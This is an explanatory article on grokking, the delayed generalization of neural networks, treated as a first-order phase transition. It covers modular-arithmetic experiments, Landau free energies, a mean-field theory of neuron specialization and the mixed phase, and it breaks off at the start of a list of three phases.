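# Grokking interpreted as a first-order phase transition

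## Delayed generalization and what makes a transition first-order

Grokking is delayed generalization. A neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, fits its training examples early but does badly on unseen examples until much later, when it gets those right too, often abruptly. Machine-learning practitioners usually expect accuracy on training and unseen examples to improve together, or accuracy on unseen examples to stop improving permanently once the network has overfitted. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described and named the effect. One explanation, from statistical physics, treats grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the boiling of water. In rival accounts, the underlying process is slow and continuous, such as the gradual shrinking of the weights, and only the accuracy curve looks abrupt.

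### Filling in a table

Power and colleagues trained small networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables. The simplest operation is modular addition. For a fixed whole number $p$, it adds two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and $p-1$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by $p$. Power and colleagues used $p = 97$, so 60 + 50 gives 13 and the full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. The experimenter draws some share of the cells at random for training (the training fraction) and keeps the rest for testing. Every number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, so the network has to work out from the equations that 60 comes just before 61.

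Power and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. At each training step, an optimizer adjusted all the weights slightly to reduce the error on a batch of training cells. In most runs they added weight decay, which continually pulls the weights toward zero, and stopped after 100,000 steps.

The curve that made grokking famous comes from a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells hardly rose above chance before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Power and colleagues trained this network without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. The held-out loss, a graded measure of error, got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it improved.

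Division modulo a prime is closely related to addition. Every nonzero remainder modulo a prime $p$ is a power of a single number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents modulo $p-1$. The multiplication table modulo $p$, leaving out zero, is therefore the addition table modulo $p-1$ with different labels, and division matches subtraction in the same way. The labels make no difference to a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division indeed needed about the same amount of data. Addition needed somewhat less, perhaps because a transformer can easily ignore the order of the two inputs.

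In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo $p = 113$, using weight decay and 30% of the 12,769 input pairs. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%. Held-out accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%, in all five runs from different random starts. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar form of regularization. But in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) observed grokking in a simpler two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, so weight decay can't be a general requirement, even if it usually speeds up grokking.

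The delay depends strongly on the training fraction. Power and colleagues measured this on a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects. Between training fractions of 25% and 30%, each percentage point of data removed raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%, which compounds to a five- to eightfold increase over the five points. The time needed to fit the training cells changed little by comparison, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, the training and held-out accuracy curves ran close together. Dramatic delays therefore occur near the smallest amount of data from which the network generalizes at all, which is one reason physicists suspected a phase boundary there.

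### The memorizing and the generalizing solution

Fitting the training cells does not by itself determine the others. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, 8,939 cells were blank, and there are $113^{8939}$ ways to fill them in, only one of which is addition. A memorizing solution is a setting of the weights that reproduces the training cells and gets the others wrong. Training can end at such a solution. For one polynomial operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalization before they stopped training, even with 95% of the table in the training set. Gromov reports the same outcome for addition when the training fraction is too small, with the training loss leveling off and the held-out loss staying high.

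A generalizing solution implements the rule. For modular addition the natural way to do so is geometric. Arrange the numbers 0 to $p-1$ evenly around a circle, like hours on a clock, and adding $y$ becomes a rotation. Gromov wrote down weights that carry this out in a network whose hidden neurons square their input. Neuron $k$ responds to the pair $(x, y)$ with

$$\left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}x + \varphi\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}y + \psi\right)\right]^2 .$$

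Expanding the square produces, among other terms, a wave in the sum $x+y$ with phase $\varphi + \psi$. The output weight from this neuron to a candidate answer $z$ is another cosine, $\cos(2\pi k z/p + \varphi + \psi)$. The product of the two waves contains the term

$$\frac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(x + y - z)\right),$$

in which the phases have dropped out. At the correct answer, where $x+y-z$ is a multiple of $p$, this term is at its maximum for every neuron, whatever its frequency $k$, so the contributions add up. At any other $z$ some are positive and some negative and they cancel. The leftover terms keep random phases and cancel too, better and better as the network gets wider.

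Trained networks come close to this construction. Gromov found approximately the same cosines, with approximately the right phases, after ordinary training. Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variance of their transformer's outputs. Deleting those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting all the others improved it slightly. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), gives a theoretical reason to expect this form. If a sufficiently wide network of Gromov's type separates right from wrong answers on the full table by the largest possible margin, then each of its neurons has a single cosine frequency, with phases that match as above.

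An experimenter can therefore measure how strongly a neuron's weights follow one of these waves. This amplitude is small in a network that has only memorized the training examples and large in one that has learned to add.

### Noisy training and free energy

In physics, such an amplitude is a candidate order parameter, a measured quantity whose value identifies the system's state. A control parameter is a quantity the experimenter sets, here the training fraction, the strength of weight decay, or the amount of noise in training. Phase transitions are defined by how the order parameter depends on the control parameter. The definition also requires a probability for each state, which a single training run doesn't provide.

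Noisy training does. In Langevin training the weights slide downhill on the loss while random kicks push them around:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\left(L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}|\theta|^2\right) + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\xi(t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the loss (half the sum of squared errors on the training set), $\gamma$ for the strength of weight decay, $\xi$ for random noise and $\sigma$ for its size. If this process runs long enough, the probability of finding the network at $\theta$ settles down to

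$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L(\theta)}{\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma|\theta|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This distribution is a Bayesian posterior. The first factor is the likelihood of the training answers, assuming each has measurement noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The second is a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2/\gamma$, which favors small weights. The formula does not depend on the starting weights or the path of training. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) build their theory on this long-run distribution in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. Power and colleagues used a different optimizer and a finite number of steps, so it is unclear how well the distribution describes their runs.

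The free energy of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of its total probability, so it depends on how well the weights in the region fit the data and on how many such weights there are, counted according to the prior. A large region of mediocre fits can have lower free energy than a tiny region of excellent ones. Each added training example is another constraint that a memorizing solution must satisfy, but a generalizing solution already fits it. It is therefore plausible that the free energies of the two kinds of solution cross as the training fraction grows.

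### A free energy with two kinds of minimum

For a system of size $N$, let the probability of finding the order parameter at the value $m$ be proportional to $e^{-N F(m)}$, so that $F$ is a free energy per unit of size. When $N$ is large, nearly all the probability sits at the lowest point of $F$. A standard textbook form, which Radzihovsky (2021), in *Landau Theory of Phase Transitions and Its Breakdown*, uses for first-order transitions, is

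$$F(m) = \frac{a}{2}m^2 - \frac{b}{4}m^4 + \frac{c}{6}m^6 .$$

The coefficient $a$ plays the part of the control parameter. Take $b = 4$ and $c = 3$. The slope $F'(m) = m(a - 4m^2 + 3m^4)$ vanishes at $m = 0$ and at

$$m^2 = \frac{2 \pm \sqrt{4 - 3a}}{3}.$$

The plus sign gives a pair of outer minima and the minus sign the tops of the hills that separate them from the center. Neither exists when $a$ is above 4/3. Since $F(0)$ is always zero, the heights are easy to compare:

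| $a$ | Outer minima at $m$ = | $F$ at the outer minima | $F$ at the hilltops | Lowest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | – | – | $m = 0$ |
| 1.2 | ±0.94 | 0.094 | 0.113 | $m = 0$ |
| 1 | ±1 | 0 | 0.074 | level |
| 0.5 | ±1.09 | −0.276 | 0.017 | outer |
| 0 | ±1.15 | −0.593 | hills gone | outer |

As $a$ falls through 1, the lowest point of $F$ jumps from $m = 0$ to $m = \pm 1$. This transition is first-order because two distinct states exist on both sides of it and their free energies cross. The lowest free energy is continuous, but its slope with respect to $a$ is 1/2 just below the transition and 0 just above. Physicists classify transitions by the lowest-order derivative of the free energy that jumps, which here is the first.

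At $a = 1$ the states have equal free energy and coexist, as liquid water and vapor can in a closed container. Both kinds of minimum exist for every $a$ between 0 and 4/3, but away from $a = 1$ one is higher than the other and is metastable. A system in the metastable minimum stays there until a random fluctuation carries it over the hill, and the typical wait grows exponentially with $N$ times the height of the hill. At $a = 1$ the height is 2/27, so the exponential factor is about 1,600 for $N = 100$ and about $10^{32}$ for $N = 1{,}000$.

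Metastability produces hysteresis, which means that the system's state depends on its history. Suppose the experimenter lowers $a$ from 1.5 too quickly for the system to cross the hill. The order parameter stays at zero past $a = 1$ until $a = 0$, where the central minimum disappears and the order parameter jumps to ±1.15. When $a$ rises again, the system stays in the outer minimum until $a = 4/3$, where the order parameter jumps from ±0.82 to zero. Radzihovsky describes the same loop in magnets when the magnetic field changes faster than the magnet can switch.

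If memorization were a metastable state, the long plateau in held-out accuracy would be the time the network spends in that state, and the sudden rise would be its escape. Similar trapping occurs in statistics. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) covers problems where the search for a signal hidden in data gets stuck in a minimum of high free energy although a better one exists. *Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) presents the conjecture that such metastable regions are hard for algorithms in general.

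### Changes that look similar

A continuous transition has no competing minimum. Flipping the sign of the quartic term gives an example, $F(m) = am^2/2 + m^4$, where the sixth-power term is no longer necessary. For positive $a$ the only minimum is at $m = 0$. For negative $a$ that point becomes a maximum and the minima lie at $m = \pm\sqrt{-a}/2$. As $a$ falls below zero, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, but the change is still singular because the slope of $\sqrt{-a}/2$ diverges as $a$ approaches zero. The system has no metastable minimum to be trapped in, so there is no coexistence or hysteresis as $a$ varies.

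A crossover lacks even a singularity. Adding a small tilt to the last example gives $F(m) = am^2/2 + m^4 - hm$ with positive $h$. The lowest minimum is then at a positive $m$ for every $a$, and it moves smoothly to larger $m$ as $a$ falls. When $h$ is tiny, the rise can look as sharp as a transition on a plot, but it stays smooth however large the system is. A magnet cooling in a constant magnetic field behaves this way, as David Tong explains in the lecture notes *From Spins to Fields*.

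Slow relaxation is different because it concerns time at a fixed setting of the control parameter. In the continuous example at $a = -1$ without noise, $m$ moves downhill according to $dm/dt = m - 4m^3$. Starting from 0.0001, it stays below a tenth of its final value for about 6.2 units of time, then passes nine tenths only 3 units later. Starting closer to zero makes the wait longer but leaves the rise just as steep. The resulting curve has a plateau and a sudden rise, much like a grokking curve, even though there is no barrier. Measuring accuracy can make the rise even sharper, since an answer counts as wrong until the correct output exceeds the largest wrong one.

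A true jump requires an infinitely large system. For any finite system, the total probability is a sum or integral of smooth functions, so averages computed from it also change smoothly. In the first-order example, the two outer minima together hold about $e^{N(1-a)/2}$ times the probability of the central one near $a = 1$. With $N = 100$, moving $a$ from 1.02 to 0.98 changes this ratio from roughly 0.4 to 2.7. With $N = 10{,}000$, the same move changes it from about $10^{-43}$ to $10^{43}$. A glass of water has so many molecules that the difference between a steep change and a true jump doesn't matter in practice. It does matter for a network that adds numbers modulo 113, where you can't tell from a single steep curve whether you are seeing a rounded jump or a crossover. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, raise this objection to much of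 the discussion of grokking as a phase transition, and ask for measurements at several sizes.

It also isn't obvious what "size" means here. Bi and colleagues increase $p$. Rubin and colleagues take the input dimension to infinity, scaling the width and other quantities with it, and compare the long-run distributions that training reaches for different amounts of data, noise levels or widths. Power and colleagues plotted accuracy against training steps in networks of one size. A jump in one of these settings needn't imply a jump in another, so the claim that grokking is first-order has no definite meaning until we specify which quantity should jump, as a function of which variable, and in which limit.

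## Reducing a trained network to the free energy of a single neuron

Langevin training assigns a probability to every setting of all the weights. The reference network of Rubin and colleagues has 105,700 weights, so nobody can plot its free energy or search it directly for competing minima. Their theory reduces the long-run distribution to a function of one number, the overlap between a single neuron's weights and the rule behind the data. This function can have a minimum at zero and two outer minima that come down to the level of the first, as in the textbook free energy for a first-order transition.

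### A target with a linear and a cubic part

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The target depends on only one direction among the inputs, a vector $w^*$ of length 1 called the teacher. With $z = w^* \cdot x$, the target is

$$y(x) = z + \epsilon\,(z^3 - 3z).$$

The main experiment has $\epsilon = -0.3$. Subtracting $3z$ makes the linear part $H_1 = z$ and the cubic part $H_3 = z^3 - 3z$ uncorrelated over Gaussian inputs, so a network can learn one without the other. The network that learns, the student, has $N$ hidden neurons:

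$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\mathrm{erf}(w_i \cdot x).$$

Here erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Training changes both the input weights $w_i$ and the output weights $a_i$. If there were no data, weight decay and noise would give each component of $w_i$ a variance of $\sigma_w^2/d$ and each $a_i$ a variance of $\sigma_a^2/N$.

Learning a linear function means estimating $d$ coefficients. A general cubic polynomial has about $d^3/6$ third-order coefficients, which is more than half a million for $d = 150$. A network that has found $w^*$ can avoid estimating most of these, because the cubic part depends only on the input's component along that direction.

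### One neuron in the average field of the others

The reduction builds on the adaptive-kernel approach in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning* (Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, 2021). In a wide network, the layers influence each other through averages over many neurons, and these averages barely fluctuate. Each neuron therefore behaves as if the averages were fixed, much as an atom in a magnet responds to the average field of the other atoms. Physicists call this a mean-field approximation.

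Let $\Delta(x) = y(x) - \bar f(x)$ be the discrepancy, the part of the target that the network's average output still misses. Take one neuron with input weights $w$ and output weight $a$. To first order in $a$, its output changes the log-likelihood of the training answers by

$$\frac{a}{\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \Delta(x_\mu)\,\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x_\mu),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The neuron helps if its response correlates with the remaining error. The prior on the output weight contributes $-Na^2/(2\sigma_a^2)$. Integrating over all values of $a$ leaves a distribution for $w$ alone, whose negative logarithm is the neuron's action:

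$$S[w] = \frac{d\,|w|^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{\sigma_a^2}{2N\sigma^4}\left(\sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \Delta(x_\mu)\,\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x_\mu)\right)^2 .$$

The first term penalizes large weights. The second makes a neuron more probable if it responds to the remaining error, whether positively or negatively, because $a$ can have either sign. This approximation drops a term in $a^2$, so it is valid only when individual output weights are very small.

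The discrepancy depends in turn on what the neurons do. They enter through the kernel, which measures how similar two inputs look to the hidden layer:

$$Q(x, x') = \sigma_a^2\,\big\langle \mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x)\,\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x')\big\rangle .$$

The average runs over the distribution $e^{-S[w]}$. The network's average output on the training set then follows from the usual formula for regression with a kernel,

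$$\bar f = Q\,(Q + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y ,$$

where $y$ and $\bar f$ list the targets and outputs for the $n$ examples and $I$ is the identity matrix. So the discrepancy determines the action, the action determines the kernel, and the kernel determines the discrepancy. To solve the theory, you look for a discrepancy that comes out of this loop unchanged.

If the width grows while $\sigma_a^2$ and the amount of data stay fixed, the second term of the action vanishes. The input weights then keep the distribution they had without data, and the network fits the examples with a fixed kernel, which is called lazy learning. At finite width, Seroussi and colleagues approximated the distribution of $w$ by a single Gaussian stretched along useful directions. Rubin and colleagues allowed a mixture of Gaussians, so different neurons can occupy different minima.

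### The action along the teacher's direction

Two more steps turn $S[w]$ into a function of one variable. The first replaces the sum over training examples with $n$ times an average over all possible inputs. In this continuum approximation only the ratio $n/\sigma^2$ matters, so doubling the data has the same effect as halving the noise variance. The kernel also stops mixing the target with other functions, and the discrepancy reduces to two unknown numbers:

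$$\Delta(x) = b\,H_1 + c\,H_3 .$$

Before training has learned anything, $b = 1$ and $c = \epsilon$. With $q = w \cdot w^*$ for the overlap between neuron and teacher, the correlations in the action have exact expressions:

$$\langle H_1\,\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x)\rangle = \frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{q}{\sqrt{1 + 2|w|^2}}, \qquad \langle H_3\,\mathrm{erf}(w \cdot x)\rangle = -\frac{4}{\sqrt\pi}\,\frac{q^3}{(1 + 2|w|^2)^{3/2}} .$$

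The other step uses the high input dimension. The part of $w$ perpendicular to the teacher is the sum of many small independent pieces, so its squared length is always close to $\sigma_w^2$. Setting it to that value gives

$$S(q) = d\left[\frac{q^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{q^2}{D}\left(b - \frac{2c\,q^2}{D}\right)^2\right], \qquad D = 1 + 2(\sigma_w^2 + q^2),$$

with the effective interaction

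$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}.$$

The overlap $q$ is the order parameter. The input dimension $d$ multiplies the whole bracket and acts as the system size, so for large $d$ nearly all neurons sit where the bracket is lowest. The control parameter $u$ grows with the square of $n/\sigma^2$ and decreases with width.

The loop between action and kernel becomes a pair of equations for $b$ and $c$:

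$$\begin{pmatrix} b \\ \sqrt6\,c \end{pmatrix} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\tilde Q + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} I\right)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ \sqrt6\,\epsilon \end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor $\sqrt6$ puts the cubic part on the same scale as the linear part. The four entries of $\tilde Q$ measure how strongly the kernel responds to each part, and each is a one-dimensional average over $e^{-S(q)}$. A computer can solve these equations quickly.

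### Why the outer minima come down

The experiment uses $\sigma_w^2 = 1/2$, which simplifies the action per input dimension to

$$\frac{S(q)}{d} = q^2 - \frac{u}{\pi}\,r\,(b - c\,r)^2, \qquad r = \frac{q^2}{1 + q^2}.$$

Here $b - cr$ grows with the overlap because $c$ is negative. This follows from the shape of erf, which bends down for large positive inputs and so has a negative cubic part, like the target. A neuron aligned with the teacher therefore reduces both the linear and the cubic error.

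The table shows what happens as the noise falls, for $n = 3000$, $d = 150$, $N = 700$ and $\sigma_a^2 = 8/N$. We assume that neurons are still centered on zero overlap and that the network has learned none of the cubic part, so $c = -0.3$.

| $\sigma^2$ | $u$ | $b$ | Variance of $q$ relative to no data | $S/d$ at $q = \pm 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 10.9 | 0.47 | 4.6 | 0.115 |
| 0.25 | 15.7 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 0.079 |
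| 0.20 | 24.5 | 0.33 | 5.7 | 0.029 |
| 0.18 | 30.2 | 0.29 | 5.9 | 0.002 |

Near $q = 0$ the action is approximately $d\,q^2(1 - ub^2/\pi)$. A larger $u$ makes this valley shallower and lets the weights spread further along the teacher. But the wider spread also improves the kernel for the linear part, which lowers $b$ and partly offsets the increase in $ub^2$, so the valley never disappears. Between the first and last rows $u$ almost triples, but the variance of $q$ rises only from 4.6 to 5.9 times its value without data. Rubin and colleagues call this gradual change Gaussian feature learning.

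The cubic error has no such feedback. A neuron with a small overlap responds to the cubic part only in proportion to $q^3$, so $c$ stays near $\epsilon$ as long as all neurons stay near zero. More data or less noise then lowers the action at large overlaps but hardly changes it near zero. Outer minima appear at a noise variance of about 0.19, and by about 0.18 they are nearly level with the central one.

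The formula for $\sigma_w^2 = 1/2$ also gives the exact point at which the minima are level, for negative $c$:

$$u = \frac{27\pi\,|c|}{4\,(b + |c|)^3}, \qquad r = \frac{2|c| - b}{3|c|}.$$

Rubin and colleagues report a critical value of about 30.2 for $\epsilon = -0.3$. The formula reproduces it with $b = 0.295$, almost exactly the value in the table's last row. The experimental settings give the same number directly:

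$$u = \frac{3000^2 \times (8/700)}{0.18^2 \times 150 \times 700} \approx 30.2 .$$

This value depends on $\epsilon$, $\sigma_w^2$ and $n\sigma_a^2/(\sigma^2 d)$, the last of which helps determine $b$. Rubin and colleagues place the new minima roughly at $q = \pm1$, but the formula puts them at about ±0.7 for $\epsilon = -0.3$ and closer to ±1 when the cubic part is stronger. If $|c|$ is less than half of $b$, the outer minima can't reach the same free energy as the center. They never exist for a purely linear target, so the first-order transition needs a part of the target that only strongly aligned neurons can help fit.

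The barrier between the minima is low at the crossing, about 0.010 per input dimension. For $d = 150$ its height is 1.6, so an overlap at the top is still about a fifth as probable as one at the bottom. The minima become sharply distinct only at much larger $d$. Beyond the crossing, neurons that move to the outer minima reduce the discrepancy that drove them there, which produces the mixed phase.

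### The experiment with 200 networks

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory by training at least four networks on each of 50 random training sets. They trained each network with Langevin noise for 360,000 epochs so that it would reach its long-run distribution. They used the reference size and versions with the width and the number of examples multiplied by 1/8, 1/2 or 2. They scaled the input dimension by the square root of the same factor, up to about 212, and adjusted $\sigma_a^2$ to keep $u$ fixed. If the theory is right, the results should approach its predictions as the networks grow.

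Every neuron in every network provides one sample of the overlap $q$. The reference size gives 140,000 samples, enough to measure the probability of rare overlaps. Rubin and colleagues compared the negative logarithm of the measured distribution with the predicted action at one noise level before the transition and one after it. The agreement extended to rarer overlaps as the networks grew. At the lower noise level, neurons aligned with the teacher had a noticeable probability.

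Rubin and colleagues also used 3,000 test inputs to measure how much of each part of the target the networks had learned. At high noise, the networks learned little of the cubic part. Its coefficient began to approach −0.3 at a noise variance of around 0.18, and this change was sharper in larger networks. The measurements deviated from the theory near the transition, which they attribute to the networks' finite size.

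None of the theory's constants were fitted to these data, so the agreement is good evidence for the action. The location of the transition is less certain because the networks had noise variances of only 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The change occurs somewhere between 0.20 and 0.15, or between $u = 24.5$ and $u = 43.5$. The sharpening with size favors a transition over a crossover, but a continuous transition would sharpen too. The evidence that the transition is first-order is the separate groups of neurons away from zero. The experiment compares long-run distributions at separate noise levels and does not test for hysteresis.

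### Fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs

The networks learned part of the cubic term from 3,000 examples. An infinitely wide lazy network has a fixed kernel that treats all cubic polynomials in the inputs alike, whichever direction they depend on. Rubin and colleagues estimate that it would need about 500,000 examples in the same setting. They counted cubic functions to get this estimate and did not train such a network.

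The proposed explanation for the difference is "assisted learning". The network can learn the linear part of the target early, which stretches the weights toward the teacher. Neurons along that direction can then also respond to the cubic part, so the network doesn't have to search through all the cubic functions.

Rubin and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the finite network needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, whereas the fixed kernel needs a number proportional to $d^3$. Their equations depend on $n$ and $\sigma^2$ only through the ratio $n/\sigma^2$, which grows as $d^2$ under their scaling. One factor of $d$ comes from the noise variance, which they shrink together with the output weights to keep the mean-field approximation accurate. Without that factor the ratio grows as $d$, which is the basis of the conjecture. For $n$ itself to grow as $d$, the noise variance has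 to shrink as $1/d$ in their scaling while the continuum approximation remains accurate. They argue, but don't prove, that the errors of the approximation stay under control in this case.

### Delayed generalization on finite data

The continuum approximation replaces the training examples with an average over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. The theory can therefore describe a sudden change in what the network learns, but not how a grokking network fits its training examples first and generalizes later. It also describes only the long-run distribution, so it doesn't include training time or the delay before generalization.

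Rubin and colleagues address the missing gap with a separate experiment in an appendix. They trained 50 networks for 7 million epochs on only 600 examples, with $d = 150$, a stronger cubic part ($\epsilon = -1.2$) and a noise variance of 0.05. They drove the transition by reducing the width from 2,800 to 1,400 and then 700. Changing the noise instead would have made the comparison less clear, because very low noise brings back the continuum limit and high noise prevents the networks from fitting even the training data.

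At width 2,800, the measured distribution of overlaps had the shape expected before the transition. At the smaller widths, its negative logarithm had two new minima, which became more pronounced as the width fell. The continuum equations give a crossing at a width of about 2,500 for these settings, with the outer minima very close to ±1. The equations therefore remain a useful guide even with 600 examples.

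The narrower networks also generalized late. At width 700, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. On test inputs, the networks' fit to the cubic part kept improving after progress on the training inputs had slowed.

This experiment shows delayed generalization in the same networks whose neurons end up in separate minima, but it doesn't show that crossing from one minimum to another causes the delay. Rubin and colleagues call a first-order transition a "potential underlying mechanism" of grokking. They compared only three widths and didn't enlarge the whole system, so the experiment also provides little evidence on whether the change would become a true jump.

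### Small output weights and wide networks

The derivation requires much smaller output weights than an ordinary network has. Under standard scaling, the prior variance of these weights is proportional to $1/N$. The reference network uses mean-field scaling, with $\sigma_a^2 = 8/N$, which makes the variance $8/N^2$. Because each neuron then contributes so little, the network has to change its input weights to fit the data, even at large width. Seroussi and colleagues likewise found that wide fully connected networks needed this kind of scaling to show appreciable feature learning. They left rigorous proofs of their approximation to future work.

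Rubin and colleagues expect their results to become exact as the input dimension $d$, the width and the number of examples grow together. The width grows as $d^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ falls as $1/d$, which makes both the mean-field approximation and the restriction to the lowest minima exact. The continuum approximation also requires the number of examples to grow faster than $d$, which conflicts with the conjecture that a number proportional to $d$ is enough.

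In *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) study inputs made of $d$ entries of ±1 and fixed-depth networks with a bounded, sufficiently smooth activation function, such as erf. They prove that the targets an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ are the same as those a network of polynomial width can learn. This makes it less of a concern that an infinitely wide network might learn things no practical network could. The theorem doesn't cover Gaussian inputs or the order of a phase transition, and it concerns the Bayesian posterior, which practical training isn't guaranteed to reach.

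### A simpler theory of when neurons specialize

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, replace the self-consistent equations with an argument about scales. They ask how unlikely it is that a random network, drawn from the prior, already computes something close to the target. If that probability is $p_0$, the posterior probability of a good network is at most $p_0\,e^{nk/(2\sigma^2)}$, where $k$ is the mean squared error of a random network. Learning can therefore begin only when

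$$n \gtrsim \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}\,\log\frac{1}{p_0}.$$

To estimate $p_0$, they compare the ways in which a random network could happen to fit the target. Suppose $M$ neurons specialize, meaning that their weights align with the teacher. Under standard scaling, an overlap of about 1 costs each of these neurons an amount of order $d$ in negative log probability. The output weights of the $M$ neurons must also combine into an output of normal size, which costs about $N/M$. The total is

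$$dM + \frac{N}{M},$$

and it is smallest for $M = \sqrt{N/d}$, where it is of order $\sqrt{dN}$. A lazy network pays about $d^3$ for a cubic target. Specialization is therefore cheaper unless the network is extremely wide, with $N$ above roughly $d^5$.

The earlier theory gives the same scaling for the threshold by a different argument, since holding $u$ constant at fixed $\sigma_a^2$ also requires $n/\sigma^2$ to grow as $\sqrt{dN}$. If the width is proportional to $d$ and the noise is fixed, the required number of examples is proportional to $d$, as the 2023 conjecture proposed, though this result is for networks with standard scaling.

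The target in the new calculation has no linear part, which also changes the role of assisted learning. With $b = 0$ and $|c| = 0.3$, the earlier crossing formula gives $u \approx 236$ instead of 30.2. At the same noise, the network needs about 2.8 times as many examples, but the number scales with $d$ in the same way. Removing the linear part has a greater effect on the hill between the minima, which at the crossing becomes about 24 times as high, at 0.25 per input dimension. The linear part may therefore matter more for how easily neurons reach the better minimum than for how much data the network needs.

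Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel tested the scaling on ensembles of 300 two-layer erf networks. When the width equaled $d$, the number of examples needed for the output to reach a tenth of full alignment with the target grew in proportion to $d$. At fixed $d$ and $n$, the number of specialized neurons grew as $\sqrt{N}$, as predicted. A tenth of full alignment marks the onset of learning, so these measurements don't establish how many examples are needed for accurate generalization.

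Under mean-field scaling, the penalty for combining the output weights rises to $N^2/M$, so about $N/\sqrt d$ neurons specialize and the total penalty is of order $N\sqrt d$. For a width proportional to $d$ and fixed noise, the required number of examples grows as $d^{3/2}$. Mean-field scaling keeps a very wide network out of the lazy regime, but in this setting it requires more data than standard scaling. The bound can become useless under mean-field scaling or very low noise, because a network may then fit the training examples without learning the target.

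The same method extends to three-layer networks and to attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. Like the earlier theory, it describes only the long-run distribution. It predicts when specialization is favorable and how many neurons specialize, but it does not independently establish that the change is first-order.

In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) also predict specialization in networks of this general kind. In their theory, neurons specialize in a sequence of events when the target's output weights differ, and collectively when those weights are equal. They compare the theory with Monte Carlo sampling and with Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks.

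The form of specialization depends on the activation function. Erf levels off, so an overlap far above 1 adds little to a neuron's output, and a wider network has more specialized neurons rather than larger overlaps. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it keeps growing. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel found that in a ReLU network that classifies inputs by the sign of a product of two numbers, a few neurons specialize and their weights grow with the network's width. The order of the transition may also change. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) reports a continuous transition in a related two-layer model, so the first-order result for erf doesn't necessarily apply to other networks.

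## The mixed phase, in which only some neurons have learned the rule

In the textbook first-order transition, the whole system changes minimum when the free energies cross, but in the two-layer network of Rubin and colleagues, only some of the neurons do. The outer minima, where a neuron's weights align with the teacher, are low only because the network still misses part of the target. If every neuron moved there, the network would fit that part and the outer minima would rise above the central one again.

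### Why the minima stay level

When the noise is lowered slightly past the crossing, the outer minima lie a little below the central one, and some neurons settle in them. These neurons respond strongly to the target, so the discrepancy shrinks. The part of the action that favors alignment is proportional to the square of the discrepancy, so it weakens for every neuron, and the outer minima rise until they are level with the central one. Lowering the noise further brings the outer minima down again, and a few more neurons specialize until the minima are level once more. Over a range of noise levels, the minima therefore stay level while the number of specialized neurons increases as the noise falls.

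Göring, Nam and colleagues describe the same feedback during training in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025). All neurons are trained on the same remaining error, but those that happen to be better aligned with the target get larger updates. As these neurons improve the prediction, the error signal fades for the others, and weight decay then mostly drives their weights. Göring and colleagues trained networks of 512 ReLU neurons with Langevin noise to output the product of four of their 35 inputs. After the transition, only 9 neurons were strongly correlated with the target.

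Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed phase to droplets in a vapor. When a piston compresses water vapor at constant temperature, the pressure rises until liquid and vapor have equal free energy, and then droplets form. Each droplet removes molecules from the vapor, so the pressure stops rising. Further compression produces more liquid at the same pressure until no vapor is left. In the network, lowering the noise corresponds to pushing the piston, and the pull of the discrepancy on each neuron behaves like the pressure. They point out that the comparison is limited because neurons, unlike droplets, have no position in space. A specialized neuron has no neighbors that it can cause to specialize and no surface that takes energy to form.

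They distinguish three phases:

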